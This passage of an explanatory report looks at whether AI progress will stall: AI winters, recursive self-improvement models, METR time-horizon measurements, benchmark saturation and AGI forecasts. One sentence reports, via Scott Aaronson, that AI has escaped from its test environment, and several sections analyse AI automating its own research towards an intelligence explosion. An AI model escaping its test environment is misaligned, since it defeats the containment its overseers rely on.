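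In 2024, larger pre-training runs alone were bringing disappointing returns, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.5. People who said AI had hit a wall were right about this, but they wrongly inferred that AI as a whole would slow down. Laboratories already had another way to turn compute into ability, which outsiders underestimated. This is a reason to distrust the next report of a wall, but laboratories may not have a replacement ready every time.

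Optimists answer the sceptics by pointing to this record. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school contest in 2024. They won Olympiad gold in 2025, and in 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. At each point critics could name something AI could not do, and within a year or two it often could. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, describes colleagues who once said they would worry when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem or escaped from its test environment. Both have now happened, and Aaronson has no patience with people who respond by naming a new condition.

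The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, made this reply much stronger. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that the company's Claude model had helped to prove it, and the community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean confirmed the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the result's significance. After earlier results, one could suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, over three decades, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

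The answer could not have been in the training data, because no one knew it. The result therefore refutes the strong claim that language models only repeat or recombine answers they have seen. It also shows that they can contribute to very long chains of reasoning if something catches their errors along the way. At least in mathematics, this weakens the arguments about unfamiliar problems and reliability.

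### How far success in mathematics carries over

Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and worries that this includes building better AI. The claim does not extend to the many kinds of work that lack such a test.

The proof Alpöge published was credible because a computer could verify every step. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that Alpöge released a four-page description and no traditional written proof. Claude drafted one, but it ran to 250,000 pages, and Alpöge considered it "slop" and unfit to inflict on other mathematicians. If Claude had written 250,000 pages on how to reform a health service, nobody could have told whether the argument was sound, and a single hidden error might have made it worthless.

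VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several AI-assisted results from November, but notes that human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the first strategies and had to interpret the results.

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this human part is larger than it looks. More mathematical statements would fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that settled each in a microsecond would not reach the interesting ones before the stars burned out, so a mathematician has to find good questions without going through the bad ones. By Ord's rough estimate, if a theorem takes 100 bits to write down, 99 of them were already in the question, because a yes-or-no answer contains only one bit of information.

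Ord ranks creating new fields above asking good questions. Someone could have explained the geometry of curved or higher-dimensional spaces to Euclid in an afternoon, yet two thousand years passed before anyone thought of it. Ord finds very little evidence that AI can do either kind of work. Researchers have no good benchmark for such work, and therefore no good training data or reward. Ord allows that AI may acquire these abilities too, perhaps very quickly.

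Ord wrote before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof does not refute the argument, because Bernhard Riemann had posed the question 167 years earlier. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, so lacking that ability was less of an obstacle than it seemed. This reply is persuasive about what AI can achieve despite its gaps, but it doesn't show that the gaps will close.

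How well success carries over thus depends on how quickly and easily results can be checked. Software comes close to mathematics because programmers can write tests, though tests rarely capture everything a customer wants. Laboratory science has definite answers too, but an experiment may take months and a drug trial years. Management, diplomacy and teaching offer few repeated trials, and many causes affect each outcome. AI could therefore become far better than people at mathematics and coding and then improve only slowly at much of the remaining work. Such systems would be very powerful but would still fall short of AGI. The stall would also be hard to recognise, because AI would keep setting records in the fields that are easiest to measure.

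Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the scepticism that is still reasonable given this evidence. A responsible sceptic, in Williams's sense, has doubts about how fast AI will improve and how uneven and powerful it will be, but does not predict that progress will soon stall or suppose that human abilities have some mysterious basis that machines can't copy.

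### Whether AGI needs a new paradigm

Many sceptics think a different kind of system could reach AGI. LeCun expects it to come from deep learning but not from language models, while Marcus thinks it will combine deep learning with something else. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes goes further and expects superintelligence, from an approach closer to how the brain works. As his position shows, the belief that language models won't reach AGI need not be reassuring.

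The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that AGI could be near even if it needs a new paradigm. The last advance of that size was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which came nine years earlier. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, sixteen years earlier. Alexander applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. In the law's usual mathematical form, the chance that the next such advance comes within x years is x / (t + x), where t is the number of years since the last one.

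| Years from 2026 | Chance of an advance as large as the transformer | Chance of an advance as large as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 10 | 53% | 38% |
| 20 | 69% | 56% |

Alexander emphasizes the near term. The chance of another advance like the transformer reaches about 25% within three years, and the chance of another like deep learning reaches the same level within five. That is too high for a government to ignore. But the same formula leaves a 31% chance of waiting more than 20 years for another transformer, and 44% for another deep learning. It also uses only the time elapsed, and it estimates when the next big advance will come but not whether that advance would be enough for AGI.

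Alexander also argues that laboratories have little reason to pursue untried methods as long as scaling works. If it stopped working, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while they tried the many existing proposals, and then further progress from where language models had left off. More researchers work on AI than ever before, and they already have the compute to test a new method at full size, whereas most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up.

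The switch to reasoning models in 2024 fits this account well. But it was comparatively easy, because reasoning models are language models with additional training and run on the same chips. A system that learned continuously, or from a robot's experience, might need different data and perhaps different hardware. In an experiment on pre-training methods from 2019 to 2026, Patel and a Princeton student found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs. This supports the view that AI can go a long way without a new paradigm. It also means that the field has had little recent practice in switching paradigms, a difficulty Patel did not intend to raise.

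### What stalled in the AI winters

AI research has lost momentum twice before. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers wrote programs that proved simple theorems, translated a few dozen selected Russian sentences and solved puzzles in tiny artificial worlds. They expected these methods to extend to real problems, but most did not, because the number of possibilities a program had to search grew exponentially with the size of the problem. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest kind of early neural network could not represent some elementary patterns.

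Funding fell after the disappointment. An American committee concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British government a damning review of AI research, and the government withdrew support from most of this research at universities. The American defence research agency DARPA cut its spending on AI at about the same time.

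Expert systems ended this first winter around 1980. Their builders avoided open-ended search by interviewing specialists and recording their knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if–then rules. One system, XCON, selected the parts for customers' computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and reportedly saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. Businesses and governments invested heavily, and Japan's Fifth Generation project was among the largest programmes.

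The second winter began in 1987, when the market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed. The systems themselves failed on cases their developers had not foreseen, could not learn, and became harder to maintain with each new rule. DARPA cut its funding again, and Japan's project closed in 1992 well short of its aims. The field recovered through methods that learned from data instead of relying on handwritten rules. Statistical methods made steady gains in speech recognition and translation during the 1990s. In 2012 a deep neural network trained on graphics chips won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and heavy investment resumed.

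In both AI winters, a particular method reached its limits and a different one later passed them, so a prediction in 1975 or 1990 that AI would never progress would have been wrong. Two cases can't prove that every stall ends, but they are a reason not to judge the whole field by the failure of a leading method. Some of the gaps alleged in today's systems also resemble earlier complaints. Expert systems, too, broke down in unfamiliar situations and didn't learn from use, and deep learning overcame part of that weakness.

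History gives less support to Alexander's few months of confusion. The first winter lasted roughly six years. The second lasted between five and 25, depending on whether one dates its end by the return of steady research progress or by the breakthrough of 2012. Researchers had popularised backpropagation, the procedure that still trains neural networks, in 1986, a year before the second winter began, but they mainly lacked the computing power and large collections of data that would show what it could do. Laboratories now have both in quantities nobody had in 1987, so a new method that could use them might spread within months. If it needed something still scarce, such as years of recorded experience from robots or workplaces, the wait could again be long.

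## Whether AI that does AI research would prevent a stall

If developers' budgets stop growing, or language models reach their limits, further progress will depend on better methods. AI systems already do part of the research that finds them. Better AI can do more of it, and the results go into building still better AI. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that it would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. A much weaker loop could prevent a stall, because it would only have to keep improvements coming.

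### How the loop speeds up or dies down

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each advance takes more work than the last. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with a toy example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, so progress is speeding up.

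The standard model expresses the same contest in symbols. The economist Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 for technology in general, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains how recent work applies it to AI:

Ȧ/A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of AI software, measured by the useful work it gets out of a chip, and Ȧ/A is its growth rate. R is the research input and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much faster software improves when research input increases. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1 and the research input stays the same, doubling A halves the growth rate.

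Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes a β of 1 and a first doubling of six months.

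| Case | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed research input, no feedback | 2 | 8 years | 256 years |
| Feedback with λ = 0.7 | 1.23 | 14 months | 39 months |
| Feedback with λ = 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months |

With a λ of 0.7, progress slows but is far from stalling. Software still improves about 54-fold in the first five years, compared with 11-fold without feedback. With a λ of 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 46 months, so something outside the model would have to end the acceleration. Genewein and colleagues note that practical limits usually bend such a curve into an S shape, and that nobody knows where those limits lie for AI research.

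Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. A ratio of 1.2 would more plausibly come from, say, a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5. Each doubling would then take 0.93 times as long as the last, so progress would accelerate more slowly.

The model also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead treats research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. Extra copies of an AI system then help less and less, because the research still has to wait for the human tasks. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their current speed, research would go at most ten times faster. To exceed that limit, AI would have to take over the remaining tasks, which probably include the judgements about research directions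 that are hardest for AI to learn.

### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers have estimated λ/β by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Most of the figures that Forethought collects come from Epoch AI. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought raised its range to between 1 and 4 to allow for gains not included in these figures, such as new abilities. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power was growing when the historical improvements were made, but is fixed in the model.

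That range is compatible with either feedback case in the table, and the data behind it are poor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several reasons. The estimates measure how efficiently developers train models, whereas the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently models run once trained. Compute was also growing at the time, so its contribution is hard to separate. It is also unclear whom to count as a researcher, because a count broad enough to include people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped would also include many who contributed nothing.

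In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measured the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that the loop could sustain an acceleration without more people or chips if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain since coding agents appeared at about 9% per point, which is below that threshold. But they found ample evidence that the gain was rising, and did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9% figure is rough because it relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers.

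### Limits from experiments and time

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks the gap is much wider, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but thinks that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Naam draws on the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger. The data are so uncertain that the choice of inputs can change the answer several-fold.

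Sceptics have a good reason to expect a weak loop, because experiments need compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu express the problem through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a laboratory can replace compute with labour. Suppose, for illustration, that compute and labour matter equally at first and that AI then supplies 100 times as much labour. If the elasticity is 2, effective research effort rises about 30-fold. If it is 1, effort rises tenfold. If it is 0.5, effort almost doubles, and adding more labour can never take it past double.

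A very large number of AI researchers may also be less useful than it sounds. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, finds that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster but helps much less with harder ones, where the gains shrink quickly. In the standard model, this would mean a low λ.

Progress is also limited by time, because training a frontier model takes months and some improvements show their value only after people have used the model for real work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on rapid technological change, argues that fixed lags of a few years would delay an acceleration without cancelling it. That is true of a delay that occurs once, but a delay in every round of the loop also limits how many rounds fit into a year. If each new model takes at least three months to train and test, there can be at most four rounds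 a year, however capable the researchers are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time per round shrinks towards zero. Even so, four better models a year would be rapid progress rather than a stall.

Forethought responds to the concerns about both compute and time. As software becomes more efficient, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Laboratories can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could remove errors before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and favour work that needs little compute, such as better tools for existing models. Training could also become faster. If it became 30 times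 more efficient, a developer could use a threefold gain to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model.

These replies make it unlikely that fixed hardware would stop software progress entirely. They are a less convincing case for an explosion, because small experiments may miss methods that work only at large scale. Forethought acknowledges that researchers may have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale of compute, and that these would run out faster if the scale stopped growing. But even in its pessimistic case, automation would postpone a stall. If the ratio is 0.7 and full automation cuts the first doubling to a month, software improves about 30-fold in the ten months after automation, then slows further.

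### Code written and research progress made

Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. But much of what laboratories publish shows only how heavily they use AI. For example, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Patel reports that Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. Over the summer, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000.

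Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents have more than doubled each Anthropic researcher's output. The estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Quality is a concern because METR's *Notes* report that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in a popular benchmark.

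Asking researchers how much faster they work is not reliable either. METR's May 2026 survey asked about value separately from speed, because people also use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing before. METR's May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Experiments have also become harder. By February, many developers were declining to join METR's 2026 productivity study because they did not want to work without AI. As a result, its data were only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown.

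METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring research progress itself. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration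 over the next year.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the published models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The sustained acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, also reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", but in the private version of the same report called a speed-up above that factor plausible.

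Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's assessment has made that part of the argument out of date. The assessment does not show that the loop can sustain itself, though. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and that a loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. AI may have given research a one-time speedup, as a better tool would, and research could then slow as ideas become harder to find.

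*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working to produce METR's result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more training compute, so if compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Cotra rounds this up to about ten because the easier ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

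The match is weaker support than it seems, because the tenfold figure depends on an assumed balance between labour and compute, and METR has found such self-reports unreliable. If the figures are roughly right, researchers who work ten times faster only double the pace of progress, which is consistent with the sceptics' argument about experiments. Cotra is more struck by the possibility that the speed-up will compound, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

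METR's result concerns well-specified tasks, where AI has also improved fastest. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could get much better at the narrow work of improving AI while its broader, economically useful abilities lag behind. AI research could then keep accelerating without producing AGI. METR also studied a company that was still increasing its spending on compute, so the assessment cannot show how much progress AI researchers would make if investors withdrew and a laboratory had fewer chips.

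## What past trends and forecasts can and cannot show

Nobody knows how limits on inputs, gaps in current methods and automated research will combine, so many forecasters extend past trends instead. They most often use METR's time horizon. Its value for predicting a stall depends on how METR calculates it and on what happens when METR's test tasks become too easy for AI.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

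Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

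p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if β is 0.6, a model succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks a tenth as long as its 50% horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR hires also start with little knowledge of the project, so an experienced employee might need much less time. GPT-5's horizon at a 50% success rate was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its reliability varied from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. People often estimate horizons at 99%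 reliability by assuming a constant error rate, which is only a rough approximation because failures cluster in particular tasks.

### How the estimates changed in 2026

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The doubling time from 2019 to 2025 stayed at 196 days, and the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days.

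Part of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new set better, but thinks its mix of difficulty differs slightly from that of the old set.

The data are weakest for long tasks. The enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's 12-hour estimate for February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6, had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to the chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

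When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest test tasks, small choices of method can change the estimate a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that Opus 4.6's estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, even though that is a better result. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve of success rate against task length drops more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduces the estimate to about seven hours, mostly because of a few machine-learning problems.

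The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. A November re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every model's horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with task length, which could happen if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

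METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in *The Information* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the report, the length of tasks they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. This measure showed no sign of a stall by late 2026.

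### How a saturated test can imitate a stall

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Its scores then stop rising, even if AI keeps improving. A recent example is Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The best score was about 5% when the tier was launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026), reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The best score had risen by more than 92 percentage points in 14 months, and it can rise by at most another 2.4. Someone who looked only at this score would think progress had stopped that September, but AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

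Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks commonly saturate within two years of release. Saturation can also make an average of several tests flatten gradually, as one test after another reaches its maximum score. This gradual flattening looks more like a real slowdown than a sudden stop does.

METR's chart had a related problem in 2026. Its longest tasks had human times of only about 30 hours, so the estimates became too uncertain to use before they could level off. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May. If progress had stalled that summer, the best-known measure of AI progress would not have shown it until METR had longer tasks.

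Longer tasks take more expert time to prepare. METR has typically collected about four human attempts per task. At that rate, 50 tasks of 40 hours each would take 8,000 hours of expert work, or about four years for one person. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that tasks also become less realistic as they get longer, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of METR's November update that capabilities are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

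### Whether progress accelerated

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of AI progress on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and one built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. It used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line meant a constant doubling time.

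Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another was a line whose slope could change once, and a third used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five bent upwards. The steepest was a hyperbola, which grows towards infinity as it approaches a fixed date.

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early results, measured the curve's errors on later ones, then added one more result to the early group and repeated this. The main score was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI also checked whether removing a few observations would change which curve scored best.

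Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so the data could not show whether progress had sped up once or was still accelerating.

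WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in recent training. The data also included only about a year from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in work that is harder to check.

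Epoch AI's study is good evidence that progress had sped up by April 2026, but it was not designed to detect an approaching ceiling. None of the study's eight curves levels off, and Epoch AI allowed those that bend to bend only upwards.

### The S-curve dispute

An S-curve, or logistic curve, rises almost exponentially at first, grows fastest at its halfway point and then levels off at a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted one to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models released up to November 2025. METR had reported that such a fit put the halfway point far in the future, but the paper's fit put it at 6 June 2025.

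METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no evidence that growth in the time horizon is slowing. Its second reason is that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Both fits used much the same data but gave different turning points, which supports this second reason.

How each team measured errors also affects the answer. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 15-minute error on a model with a horizon of two and a half hours counts 14 times as much as predicting zero for a model with a four-minute horizon. The newest few models therefore largely determine their curve. Ge and colleagues concede that their comparisons with METR's curve are not fair, because the two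 were fitted in different ways.

Later results have refuted the simple S-curve, which always levels off at twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed turning point with a horizon of 138 minutes on METR's original tasks, so a curve passing near it could never rise much above four and a half hours. Even with GPT-5's higher score on the revised tasks, the ceiling would be about seven hours. By November 2026, models were completing week-long tasks.

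Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for a language model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. They proved that a series of S-curves can look like continuous exponential growth until the last one passes its turning point. They estimated that basic ability passed its turning point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Their model's forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

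The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November counts against that forecast too. Ge and colleagues presented it as a plausible alternative to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they asked others to test it on later data. Their general idea has held up better than their dates. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models had brought a new and faster trend, and a trend that depends on one new technique may end when developers have made full use of that technique. *METR Time Horizons*, published in February 2026, forecasts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of laboratories' computing budgets. The pace had not dropped by November, but the forecast also covers 2027.

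### Why the data cannot rule out a ceiling

If capability y follows an S-curve with ceiling K, its growth rate is:

growth rate = r × (1 − y/K)

When logistic growth has reached 5% of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 5% below that of a pure exponential. If the initial doubling time was 4.3 months (131 days), the current doubling time would be 4.5 months. Yet the halfway point would be only about 18 months away, since the time left is ln(19)/r, where r is the initial growth rate.

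Suppose, for illustration, that today's horizon is a 40-hour working week and that the ceiling is 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. The table compares this S-curve with an exponential that keeps doubling every 4.3 months.

| Months from now | Horizon with no ceiling | Horizon with an 800-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 6 | 105 hours | 97 hours |
| 12 | 277 hours | 214 hours |
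| 18 | 728 hours | 391 hours |
| 24 | 1,915 hours | 573 hours |

After six months, the two curves differ by about 8%. METR's confidence intervals have often extended a factor of two in each direction, so no one could use such measurements to tell them apart. Even after a year, the gap would be smaller than the usual uncertainty about a single model.

Measuring many models narrows the uncertainty about the trend, but it would still give only a short warning of a stall. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 extends to 161 days. In this example, growth would not slow to that rate until the horizon reached about 19% of its ceiling, nine months before the halfway point. In practice, detecting the slowdown could take longer, because an estimate of the current pace has to rely on the latest few models. An unbroken exponential trend is therefore good evidence that a stall has not begun,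 but weak evidence about the next two years. Judging whether a ceiling is likely requires other evidence, such as the supply of chips or the abilities that current training fails to teach.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, so it can't establish that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall.

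Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each task in METR's data was for AI, then compared that with the time people needed. Difficulty generally rose with the time people needed, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon went from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why much longer tasks should follow the same pattern.

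This could mislead forecasters in either direction. If 200-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than 40-hour ones, the horizon could jump after a modest improvement. If they are much harder, because they require people to agree on goals or wait for results, the horizon could level off even as models kept improving.

### How forecasts of AGI have moved

Forecasters combine trends like these with judgement about what AGI requires. Their dates differ by decades, partly because they forecast different things.

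| When made | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Survey of AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| July 2025 | Eli Lifland | AGI | Median 2033 |
| January 2026 | Eli Lifland | AGI | Median 2035 |
| November 2026 | *AI 2027* authors | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| November 2026 | Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
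| November 2026 | Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The survey was published in 2025 but conducted in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Its median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey held the year before. Respondents put the full automation of labour in 2116, 69 years later. Some of that gap allows for the time businesses need to adopt the technology. But Sarma and colleagues report that the wording of a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, so the 2047 median is weak evidence of what researchers believe now.

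*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters who wrote it work with the AI Futures Project and have since moved their own forecasts both earlier and later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that one of them, Lifland, moved to later dates after corrections to the group's model and early results from a new one.

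Forecast dates moved closer again in April 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's trend was faster and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower the required time horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. With horizons doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date about six months closer.

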